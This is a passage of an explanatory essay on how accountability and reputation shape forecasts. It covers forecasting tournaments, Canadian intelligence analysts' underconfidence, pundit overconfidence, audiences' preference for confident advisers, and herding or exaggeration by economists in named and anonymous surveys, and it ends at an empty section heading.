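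The objection about feedback seems especially strong. Outcome-accountable forecasters got a precise score soon after each question closed, while process-accountable forecasters got a monthly score based partly on habits nobody had told them about, and they didn't see their peer ratings until after the first three months. The experiment therefore varied both evaluation and feedback, and a better version of the process condition might have closed the gap. The result is still strong evidence against the general claim that judging people on results harms their judgment, at least when they face many questions that resolve within months.

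### Better explanations for other people

Process accountability did have one clear benefit. The raters could change their own forecasts after reading a comment and say which comment had persuaded them. In an example from the *Appendix*, a forecaster explains why a no-fly zone over Syria is unlikely, citing its cost, Syrian air defences and Russian opposition. A rater who had given it 30% reads the comment and lowers the forecast to 15%. No one announced a no-fly zone before the deadline, so the comment had made the rater's forecast more accurate.

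Of the comments they read, raters updated their forecasts after 10.6% of those from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these updates were in the right direction. The process group's comments prompted updates more often, but the average gain in accuracy per update was about the same for all three groups. The process group's comments earned slightly higher ratings, mostly because they were longer and used more of the training concepts.

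Forecasters under hybrid accountability were individually about as accurate as those under outcome accountability, and their comments were almost as persuasive as those written under process accountability. Their averaged forecasts were slightly worse, but an organisation whose members rely on one another's reports might reasonably accept that.

### Forecasters who answered to nobody

All 1,850 people in the main experiment were accountable for something, so it cannot show whether accountability itself helps. Chang and colleagues used a separate platform for that comparison, where the averaged forecasts of people with no accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for people accountable for outcomes. The difference is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 55% instead of 62%, and is more than twice the gap between process and outcome accountability.

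The paper is inconsistent about how people were assigned to these two groups. In the participants section, the researchers write that they recruited people to the separate platform through media coverage and then randomly assigned them either to outcome accountability with about 15 minutes of training or to no accountability. In the results, right after reporting the two scores, they write that the groups "were not well matched" and that assignment to the control group was not random.

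Both statements could be true if the researchers randomised people within the separate platform but not between it and the main experiment. The figures fit this explanation, because the outcome group in the main experiment had a slightly different score, 0.277, and so appears to have been a different set of people. In that case, 0.411 and 0.282 are the scores of randomised groups. If the researchers instead compared people across platforms, some of the gap may reflect who signed up, since the separate platform had looser entry requirements.

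Even with random assignment, this comparison would not isolate the effect of accountability. The control group had no training, although the main experiment suggests that this mattered little. More importantly, it received no feedback on its methods or results. (This contradicts a statement elsewhere in the paper that forecasters in all conditions received regular feedback.) Someone who learns that her 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time can correct them whether or not she has to answer to anyone. The comparison is a good reason to score forecasters and tell them the results, but it does not show that expecting to answer for a forecast is enough to improve it.

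Chang and colleagues also estimate that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability. They put its advantage at 0.23 standard deviations over process accountability and 0.49 over no accountability, which implies that process accountability had an advantage of 0.26 over none. But nobody compared process accountability directly with none, and the calculation treats the two platforms as interchangeable.

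*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, however, reports that accountability generally did not improve judgments on highly unpredictable or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. Certain kinds of accountability helped in some settings.

### Blame for misses and blame for false alarms

A 2007 directive sets out eight standards for analysis in the US intelligence agencies. Tetlock and Mellers observe that the standards emphasize process. Seven concern such things as describing sources and arguing logically, and the eighth requires accuracy only as far as the available information allows. Analysts also answer to politicians, who tend to judge the agencies by their most spectacular failures.

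In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers use the term "accountability ping-pong" for the way blame for one kind of error pushes an agency towards the opposite kind. Critics blamed the agencies for missing connections in the evidence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and for reading too much into the evidence after American forces found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. An agency criticised for a miss starts to issue warnings on weaker evidence, which produces false alarms. Once it is known for false alarms, it demands stronger evidence, which makes the next miss more likely.

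In an invented example of the trade-off between misses and false alarms, analysts give each foreign government an instability score. The scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for stable governments and on 1 for unstable ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If analysts issue a warning whenever the score exceeds 0.5, they correctly flag 69% of unstable governments and wrongly flag 31% of stable ones. If they lower the threshold to 0 after a scandal over a miss, they flag 84% of unstable governments but also 50% of stable ones. Raising it to 1 after a scandal over a false alarm reduces those figures to 50% and 16%. Better evidence or analysis would move the two curves further apart. If their centres were 2 apart, a threshold of 1 would flag 84% of unstable governments and only 16% of stable ones.

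Analysts can also protect themselves by not giving a number. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical estimate about North Korea, which expects threats to continue but raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts in either a confrontational or conciliatory direction". Its writer could claim success after almost anything, from war to economic reform. Readers might take a phrase like "quite possible" to mean one in ten or seven in ten. The pressure that might lead analysts to adjust a stated probability can thus lead them to leave it out, and then nobody can check their calibration.

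Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies record numerical probabilities and score them. This would also test whether analysts whose methods please their managers make more accurate forecasts, a theory the agencies had relied heavily on without checking. The tournament later provided something close to this test. Forecasters with better Brier scores wrote comments that raters found more useful, but the correlation was only 0.27 in magnitude, so a manager who judged accuracy by the quality of explanations would often be wrong.

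Scoring analysts on accuracy would not stop them from being blamed for their errors. The Brier score penalizes a probability that was too low the same as one that was equally far too high, but politicians don't see the two errors as equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, remark that analysts whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim.

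### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

One intelligence unit had already been keeping the kind of record that Tetlock and Mellers recommended. Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where analysts attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Officials who received the finished reports saw only words, such as "very unlikely" for a probability of 10%. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011.

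The forecasts were very accurate. In 94% of cases the probability was on the correct side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074 on the single-event scale, or about 0.15 on the tournament's scale. When the analysts erred, they were mostly underconfident. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the miscalibration by treating 75% as 90%, 90% as certainty, and 25% as 10%. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, though they chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts.

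The underconfidence was greater for forecasts that experts classed as harder (a median of 10.6 points, against 4.4 for easier ones) and for those they classed as more important to policy (7.1 points, against 4.4 for less important ones). People usually become overconfident on hard questions, so Mandel and Barnes looked for an explanation in the analysts' working conditions. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and they know that an error on an important subject will have serious consequences. Accountability had also reduced overconfidence in laboratory experiments.

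The explanation is plausible, but Mandel and Barnes could not test it, because every analyst in the division was accountable. They instead compared the analysts with the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research, who were overconfident and whose forecasts were analysed anonymously. Those experts also faced very different questions. Tetlock and Mellers note that the experts' worst forecasts often looked five years ahead or more, whereas 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. They add that the best teams in the forecasting tournament, forecasting over similar periods to the Canadian analysts, had similar Brier scores.

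The Canadian questions may also have been easy. More than half of the forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts gave 0 or 10% to things that did not happen and 90 or 100% to things that did. Mandel wrote in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options* that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. But he and Barnes argue against this explanation because the analysts were more underconfident on harder questions. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up on forecasts expressed in words, found underconfidence again and no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' success.

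However, the difficulty ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because experts made them in retrospect, when it is hard to judge how uncertain a question had been. If a hesitant forecast made a question seem harder to them, correct but hesitant forecasts would end up in the "harder" group, and that group would look underconfident whatever the analysts' working conditions.

The scale may also have made analysts look underconfident. They could choose only nine values, and the highest below 100% was 90%. An analyst who thought an event was 97% likely had to choose either 90% or 100%, and if she disliked claiming certainty, she would choose 90%.

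Accountability could also have led analysts to overstate the probability of threats, if they mainly feared blame for missing one, instead of moderating their forecasts in both directions. The Canadian analysts showed no general tendency to overpredict. On average, their forecasts were within about one percentage point of how often the events happened. This doesn't rule out overstated threats, because the forecasts mixed threats with other events, and some predicted that something would not happen. Analysts could also have avoided commitment by giving middling probabilities, but they placed few forecasts in the middle of the scale. Mandel and Barnes infer a professional norm of being informative without overstating, which fits the data better than simple fear of blame.

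The modest difference between more and less important forecasts is the best evidence that accountability had an effect. Importance and difficulty together explained only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. Important forecasts may also have been discussed more, and colleagues who compromise on a number tend to settle on a moderate one. The probabilities were recorded after review by managers and often consultation with other experts, so we cannot tell from them whether an analyst was privately unsure or became more cautious when asked to defend her number. Comparing her first draft with the version her manager approved would help to separate these explanations.

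## Political pundits and the rewards for confident predictions

Unlike the Canadian analysts, whose managers and officials could hold a mistake against them, political commentators on television answer to producers and viewers, who rarely keep records and may enjoy a bold forecast more than a careful one. The best-known evidence on such commentators comes from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which describes the overconfident experts that Mandel and Barnes compared with their analysts. Tetlock found that prominent experts were more overconfident than obscure ones. His study could not show that publicity caused the difference, though people often interpret it that way.

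### Forecasts from 284 experts

Over about twenty years, Tetlock collected some 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The subjects included the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, according to Collins's summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock scored the forecasts for calibration and discrimination.

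The experts were poorly calibrated. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that events to which they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. Some of the ten-year forecasts were far worse. In *the problem with punditry*, a newspaper article about the project, Tetlock reports that optimists gave an average of about 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. If every one of the optimists' forecasts had been exactly 65%, their Brier score would have been

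(0.65 − 0.15)² + 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38.

Someone who knew only that there were three possible outcomes would have given every optimistic scenario a probability of one third and scored 0.16.

In his review *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes the finding in Tetlock's book that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who "eked out existences far from the limelight". CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) called fame the one consistent difference between better and worse forecasters. That is too strong, because Tetlock also found consistent differences between styles of thinking.

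Tetlock's newspaper article measures prominence by Google hits, which is crude. A count of hits does not distinguish an expert whom producers invite every week from one whom people keep ridiculing, and it is a poor guide to how much publicity someone had when they made a forecast.

The relationships were also modest. Experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less famous (0.28). If this balanced style were the only thing connecting fame to overconfidence, the correlation between those two would be about 0.37 × 0.28, or 0.10, which would be too weak to infer much about any particular pundit. A much stronger correlation would suggest that something else also connected them, or that the measure of style was noisy.

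### What the promise of anonymity rules out

Many of Tetlock's experts were wary of taking part, so he had to promise them public anonymity. *Forecasting Tournaments* notes that the study had no public winners or losers.

The public never saw these forecasts with names attached, which undermines the simplest explanation that the famous experts were overconfident because the public was watching. The obscure experts were also overconfident, but less so.

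Publicity could still have affected the experts' confidential answers indirectly. A pundit who has predicted the break-up of Canada on television may feel obliged to repeat the prediction in a confidential questionnaire, much as some economists give the same forecast in anonymous and public surveys. Years of arguing on air might also have made the experts overconfident in their private beliefs, which a promise of anonymity would not correct.

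The experts in Tetlock's study gave their forecasts in questionnaires and did not repeat them in public, so the two can't be compared. They may have been bolder on television, in which case his figures would understate how overconfident their public statements were.

### Why prominent experts might be more overconfident

The media may select experts who are already confident. Tetlock asks readers to imagine a media executive choosing between an expert who weighs both sides and expects more of the same, and one who describes radical Islamists seizing control and oil prices soaring. The second makes better television. On this account, experts are confident before they become famous, and fame doesn't change how confident they are.

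Another possibility is that prominence itself makes experts more confident. They get attention for bold claims and seldom suffer when the claims are wrong. In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock adds that pundits want to defend their past positions, claim credit and show loyalty to their political side. His example is Dick Morris, who told Fox News viewers to expect a surge for Mitt Romney that never came. Tetlock thinks a partisan pundit can survive such an error because the "home team" will look after him. Incentives like these could make a pundit's public statements differ from his beliefs.

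A third account is that one style of thinking produces both fame and overconfidence, so pundits who think this way would probably be overconfident even without media attention. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels for two kinds of thinker. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big theory, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and concede points to their opponents. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) note that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, but hedgehogs got more hits on Google. Hedgehogs also learned more slowly when events surprised them. According to Collins, they revised their beliefs by about 19% of the amount that their own earlier probabilities implied, compared with 59% for foxes.

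Tetlock writes that causality "surely flows in both directions", but both of his examples start with overconfidence. In one, overconfident experts attract attention because they are more quotable, and in the other, they seek it out. Neither example shows fame making someone overconfident. To test for that, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they became well known and see whether their probabilities became more extreme without becoming more accurate. Comparing famous and obscure experts at one time cannot separate these three explanations, which may all be partly true.

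### Whether audiences prefer confident advisers

All three accounts assume that somebody rewards confidence, and researchers can test this by giving people a choice of advisers. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students were shown two fictional financial advisers who had judged the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the direction right equally often, yet two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

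Such a preference can lead people to choose the less accurate adviser. Suppose, in an invented example, that both advisers get the direction right for 16 of the 24 stocks. The moderate one always gives 65% to the direction she favours, and the extreme one always gives 90%. Their average Brier scores are 0.22 for the moderate adviser and 0.28 for the extreme one. Someone who knew nothing about stocks and said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the extreme adviser's score.

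The students thought the extreme adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought he had been right more often. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, meaning that people treat confidence as evidence of knowledge. The heuristic is often sensible, because people who know more are usually more confident, but it fails when an adviser overstates his confidence.

Advisers seem to notice that confident advice sells. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some advisers knowingly exaggerate because they expect to benefit. In the experiments in Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), volunteers sold advice to other volunteers. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes one of these experiments, in which buyers had to guess people's weights. Before paying, buyers could see how confident each adviser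 was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen.

The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise estimates as the rounds went on. This trend disappeared when each buyer could only accept or refuse a single adviser. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but advisers' confidence influenced their choices more. These experiments come closer than Tetlock's data to showing that competition for an audience changes what people say. However, the advisers were volunteers with no reputations outside the laboratory, and their growing precision does not show whether they believed their estimates.

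Audiences may object less to uncertainty than the rewards for confident pundits suggest. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with about 4,800 participants, who predicted uncertain events after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a numerical probability or a range, or said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

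An adviser can state an uncertain forecast confidently, for example by saying "I'm confident that the chance is 60%". Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that people reward the confident delivery and don't generally object to the 60%, so experts can state the probability they hold without apologising for it.

The result is hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's, because their moderate adviser also gave numbers and people still preferred the extreme one. Part of the explanation may be that people distrust confident forecasts of events they know are unpredictable. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when there were signs that the situation was fairly certain. However, Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students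 who enjoyed effortful thinking had, if anything, a stronger preference for the extreme adviser, so a thoughtful audience won't necessarily reward caution.

Palmeira and Heath also found that people take variation in an adviser's confidence as a sign of expertise. An adviser who is very sure about some questions and doubtful about others can seem more expert than one who is fairly sure about everything, even if her average confidence is lower. That should help a forecaster with good discrimination if the audience sees several of her forecasts.

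### When people can see the errors

Price and Stone's students preferred overconfidence, but other research found that it can backfire. Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) gave people invented eyewitness testimony in which a witness turned out to have made an error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did less harm to a hesitant one's. They suspect that the results differed from Price and Stone's because Tenney's participants could easily compare a witness's confidence with the facts.

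Their own experiments varied how easy that comparison was. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received advice, and could then revise their estimates. They could win prizes for accuracy, and they knew the adviser had seen a full-length picture. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an adviser who was either confident (95% sure on average) or cautious (30% sure), and either right or wrong five times in a row.

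In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. Among advisers who had been right, participants rated the confident ones slightly more credible than the others, at 4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale. Among advisers who had been wrong, they rated the confident ones clearly less credible, at 2.23 against 2.84.

The second experiment had 377 participants. One group got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, another got none, and a third could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far they moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely.

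| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the difference in influence between confident and cautious advisers was small enough to be chance. Accuracy mattered much more, with participants moving 0.82 of the way towards accurate advisers and 0.53 of the way towards inaccurate ones. Without feedback, participants could not tell good advice from bad, and confident advisers had far more influence than cautious ones.

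The results for people who could buy feedback are the most relevant to punditry, because viewers can usually check a pundit's record but have to spend time doing it. Of the participants with a confident adviser, 35% ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to check, while the adviser's actual accuracy made no difference to how often they checked. An overconfident pundit may benefit both from seeming to know more and from being checked less often.

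Even with free feedback, people whose adviser was wrong every time moved about halfway towards the advice, perhaps because they knew the adviser had seen a better photograph. Viewers might likewise keep giving weight to an inaccurate pundit who has a professorship or contacts in government.

The advisers in Sah and colleagues' study also made errors that nobody could dispute, because participants saw the exact weight within moments. Pundits more often make vague predictions about distant events, and they can excuse a miss by saying that the event nearly happened or will happen later.

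### When a correct extreme forecast is a bad sign

An audience that checks only a pundit's most famous success may overrate the pundit's judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare and hard to foresee, so careful forecasters seldom predict them. People who overreact to weak evidence predict them often, so they are over-represented among those who turn out to be right.

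Suppose there are 80 careful forecasters and 20 doomsayers, and that a financial crash happens in one year out of ten. The careful forecasters have some skill, so each has a 20% chance of predicting a crash before a crash year but only a 1% chance before a calm year. Each doomsayer has an 80% chance of predicting a crash in any given year, whatever the evidence.

| | 80 careful forecasters | 20 doomsayers |
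|---|---|---|
| Expected number who predict the crash in a crash year | 16 | 16 |
| Expected false alarms per person in nine calm years | 0.09 | 7.2 |

When the crash comes, half of the people who predicted it are doomsayers, although doomsayers make up only a fifth of the group. A producer who knows only that a forecaster predicted the crash should raise the probability that she is a doomsayer from 20% to 50%. But if the producer also knows that the forecaster raised no false alarm in nine calm years, her correct prediction is strong evidence of skill, because a doomsayer would almost never go that long without predicting a crash.

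The conclusion depends on the mix of forecasters and on how well the careful ones predict crashes. If the careful forecasters could foresee 90% of crashes, 72 of them would call the next one alongside the 16 doomsayers, and a correct call would be a sign of good judgment. Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their argument in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts for the *Wall Street Journal*.

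Their argument holds even if the doomsayers believe their own predictions. Publicity makes the problem worse if the media celebrate people who predicted the crash and forget the false alarms. Honest but reckless forecasters then become famous, and more careful ones learn that an occasional wild prediction might benefit them.

### Keeping score in public

Tetlock proposes publishing pundits' track records so that audiences can see when they are trading accuracy for entertainment, and he hopes that pundits would respond with more humility. The forecasting tournaments he later helped run offer some support for this. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. Overconfidence averaged only about 3 percentage points, and about 1 point among people who were trained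 and worked in teams. Tetlock said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the organisers could not pay people for accuracy, so the forecasters were competing for reputation and status.

The contrast with Tetlock's earlier experts is sharp, but they faced different questions and, as Moore and colleagues point out, lacked training, practice and prompt feedback. Training, practice or feedback alone might have reduced their overconfidence without a public ranking.

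Scoring may also do too little to deter exaggeration when an expert is already nearly sure. At the same Edge event, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an analyst who says 95% and is right does fine, while one who says 100% and is right becomes the "go-to person". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman replied that someone who believes 95% might do best to say 100%. Under the Brier score, that exaggeration worsens the analyst's expected score, based on her own belief, only from 0.0475 to 0.05, so even a small boost to her career would make up for it. Tetlock noted that under some other proper scores, a forecaster who wrongly claims certainty is penalized so heavily that she can never recover.

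A league table that celebrates only the winner would also reward exaggeration, judging by LeCompte's review for investors of a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler. Publishing each pundit's average score over many questions, including false alarms, would give pundits less reason to gamble.

A published record works best for questions that resolve clearly and soon, because the audience then gets something like the free feedback in Sah and colleagues' experiments. It would have done little to restrain Tetlock's optimists and pessimists, who were forecasting ten years ahead.

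## Economic forecasters in a named survey and an anonymous one

Economists who forecast next year's growth can be checked against an official figure soon after the year ends, unlike pundits, who can often avoid being checked by making vague or distant predictions. Two American surveys have collected such forecasts. The magazine *Business Week* printed economists' forecasts with their names at the end of each year, whereas the Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies individual forecasts only by code number. In the 1990s, one economist found that forecasters in the named survey strayed further from the consensus as they became established, but another got contradictory results from the anonymous survey. Evidence from other surveys counts against anonymity as the explanation, though it seems the natural one.

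Most of these forecasts are single figures, such as growth of 3%, rather than probabilities. A "radical" forecast here is one far from the consensus, which economists define as the average of everyone's forecasts.

### Experience and distance from the consensus

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002, first circulated in 1995), Lamont tested whether economists use their forecasts to manage their reputations. According to Mitchell and Pearce, in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (2004), he assumed that a forecaster's pay falls as her error grows and may also depend on how far her forecast is from the average of the others. She has a reason to herd if distance lowers her pay, and to anti-herd, which Lamont calls "scattering", if distance raises it.

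Lamont could not observe forecasters' pay, so he looked at their experience. He argued that forecasters who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to move closer to or further from other forecasters' predictions as they got older. Reputational incentives, however, probably change over a career. A young economist might make extreme forecasts to get noticed and become cautious later, or she might stay close to the consensus until she was secure enough to depart from it.

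The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes Lamont's sample of forecasts of output, unemployment and consumer prices, made by 118 economists and 15 econometric models between 1971 and 1992. Lamont measured how far each forecast was from the average of the others, and regressed that distance on the forecaster's experience and on whether the forecaster was self-employed. For growth in gross national product, forecasts were another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for every ten additional years of experience, which is a lot when growth is often only 2 or 3%. The more radical forecasts were generally less accurate, so accuracy got worse as forecasters became established.

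Experience itself may have had little effect. Forecasters who stayed with one employer hardly changed, while the forecasts of 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names became much more scattered. "When you own your own firm, you just want publicity more," Lamont told the magazine. Mitchell and Pearce add that accuracy no longer declines with age once the regression controls for self-employment. The sample is small, though, and economists who leave a bank to set up on their own may already be more contrarian than their colleagues.

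Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on the anonymous survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. He pointed to a methodological difference between the surveys and suggested a more general theory of forecasting that would account for both results. Anonymity is an obvious possible explanation, since the founder of a consultancy gets no publicity from a bold forecast that nobody can trace to her.

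If names explained the pattern in *Business Week*, however, other named surveys should show it too. Mitchell and Pearce examined the *Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly survey, which prints each economist's name and employer beside the forecast. Between 1982 and 2002, participants' forecasts moved slightly closer to the average as they gained experience. Someone with ten years in the survey was about 0.04 percentage points closer than a newcomer on interest rates, and a little less than one yen closer on the dollar–yen exchange rate. Mitchell and Pearce also cite Pons-Novell's study of unemployment forecasts in the anonymous Livingston survey.

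| Survey | Names printed beside forecasts | Distance from the average as experience grew |
|---|---|---|
| *Business Week* (Lamont) | Yes | Increased |
| *Wall Street Journal* (Mitchell and Pearce) | Yes | Decreased slightly |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (Stark) | No | Contradicted Lamont's result |
| Livingston (Pons-Novell) | No | Did not increase |

The results of the two named surveys differ, so naming forecasters cannot explain the pattern on its own. Economists who made extreme and inaccurate forecasts for the *Wall Street Journal* may also have dropped out to avoid bad publicity, which would make the experienced participants look more moderate.

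The *Wall Street Journal* survey gave more support to Lamont's finding about founders. Economists whose firms were named after them made forecasts that were further from the average than other economists' forecasts, by 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points for interest rates and by about 1.7 yen for the exchange rate. But when Mitchell and Pearce allowed for each forecaster's usual distance from the average, the differences between types of employer were no longer statistically significant. The data therefore show that different kinds of people forecast differently, but they can't show that starting a firm changes how someone forecasts.

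### What else differs between the two surveys

*Business Week* asked for forecasts once a year, while the Philadelphia survey asks about 40 forecasters every quarter for forecasts of the current quarter and the next four. According to Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, *Business Week* also published a write-up of the economist who had come closest the year before, with a photograph and the name of the firm. This gave consultants looking for clients a good reason to take part. They have much less reason to fill in an anonymous questionnaire, so the two surveys may attract different people. The Philadelphia survey's code numbers also make it hard for outsiders to identify the founders of firms that bear their own names, who seem to have produced most of Lamont's result.

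The biggest problem for the comparison is that economists tend to send the same forecast to both kinds of survey. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) reports that Lamont confirmed this, as did Dean Croushore, an economist who has written about the Philadelphia survey. Copying saves effort, and forecasters may also worry that the organiser will notice if their anonymous forecast differs from their published one. If everyone did this, anonymity would have no effect on the forecasts, and the conflict between Lamont's and Stark's results would have to come from differences in the participants, the questions or the analysis.

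Economists have also interpreted the same raw comparison in opposite ways. Forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey are more spread out than those in the named *Business Week* survey. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) suggested that the anonymous survey might have less herding, while Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, suggested that it might have more exaggeration. Both papers called for more careful investigation. To choose between these interpretations, economists need a theory of what honest forecasts would look like and how reputation would distort them.

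### Being wrong alone

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) proposed the best-known model of reputational herding. As Marinovic and colleagues describe it, two people make decisions one after the other, and each cares only about appearing well informed. The crucial assumption is that well-informed people tend to receive similar evidence.

In an invented example, half of all forecasters are competent. Competent forecasters all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while incompetent ones see evidence no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows who is competent, and a boom and a slump are equally likely. The first forecaster predicts a boom, but the second forecaster's evidence points to a slump.

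Suppose that clients expect both forecasters to report their evidence honestly. Once the clients see what happens, they revise their initial 50% estimate that the second forecaster is competent. Bayes' rule gives these figures:

| | She agreed with the first forecaster | She disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Her prediction was right | 65% | 53% |
| Her prediction was wrong | 46% | 13% |

If both forecasters are wrong, the second forecaster's reputation suffers little, because evidence sometimes misleads all the competent forecasters at once. Her reputation suffers far more if she alone is wrong, because a competent forecaster would probably have seen what the first one saw. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so she thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely. She therefore predicts a boom, which gives her an expected reputation of about 56%, compared with 33% for predicting a slump.

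The second forecaster's clients lose out because they don't learn about her evidence. If they had known about it, they would have put the chance of a boom at 50%, but after hearing only the first forecast they put it at 65%. Once they realise that she copies the first forecaster, they learn nothing from her agreement.

### Appearing to have better evidence

A forecaster can also have a reason to stay near the consensus even when she has nobody to copy. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) describe an economist who combines public information with private evidence, such as the output of her own model. Clients later compare her forecast with the outcome to judge how good her private evidence was.

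Suppose public information suggests growth of 2%, an economist's model predicts 4%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%, halfway between them. If clients expect honesty, they will infer from this forecast that her model predicted 4%. But she expects growth of about 3%, so she expects the model to look wrong by a point. She would rather have clients think it predicted 3%. An honest economist whose model predicted 3% would forecast 2.5%, so she reports 2.5%.

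In general, let ν be the precision of the public information (one divided by its variance) and τ the precision of her own evidence. The honest forecast gives her evidence a weight of

w = τ / (τ + ν),

and the forecast that most improves her reputation gives it a weight of w². In the example w is 0.5, so the weight falls to 0.25. She has no reason to shade her forecast if there is no public information or if her own evidence is perfect, because then w is 1.

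Shading forecasts this way works only on clients who take them at face value. If clients expect shading, they will correct for it, and she will want to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no stable arrangement lets clients recover her exact evidence. Cruder messages, such as "above 2%" or "below 2%", can be stable. If both sources of information have a standard deviation of one percentage point, clients should read these two messages as forecasts of 2.56% and 1.44%. An economist whose model gives 4% then sends the same message as one whose model gives 2.1%.

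The economist's wish to look well informed makes her forecasts less accurate, though it does not bias them towards the consensus. Her crude forecasts have an average squared error of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for honest forecasts and 1.00 for always forecasting 2%.

In the model, forecasters know no more about their own ability than their clients do. If they knew they were good, they would have an incentive to exaggerate, because better evidence justifies larger departures from the consensus. Older forecasters may have a clearer idea of their own ability, which would fit Lamont's finding that they deviate more from the consensus. But in a model by Prendergast and Stole, people become more cautious with experience. Reputational models can therefore explain an effect of experience in either direction, so Lamont's test is weak evidence for any one of them.

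### Competing to be closest

Contests give forecasters a different incentive. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model, many economists submit forecasts at the same time, and the closest share a prize. The economist whose model predicts 4% still has her best chance of being exactly right if she says 3%. But her rivals also give weight to the public figure of 2%, so fewer of them will be right if growth is far from 2%. Moving slightly above 3% barely reduces her chance of winning, and if she wins, she shares the prize with fewer people.

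Her rivals reason in the same way, and the forecasts spread out until nobody gains by moving further. At that point, each forecaster gives her own evidence a weight of

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν,

which is about 0.62 when the two sources are equally reliable. She therefore forecasts 3.24%. The same economist with the same beliefs would say 2.5% to impress trusting clients, 3% if she were honest and 3.24% to win a contest.

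Exaggeration at least preserves her information. A reader who understood the contest could work back from 3.24% to the model's 4%, but couldn't do so if she had said only "above 2%". Marinovic and colleagues combine both incentives in one model and find that they can cancel out exactly, so forecasters can report honestly even when they have reasons to distort their forecasts.

### Employers who gain from publicity

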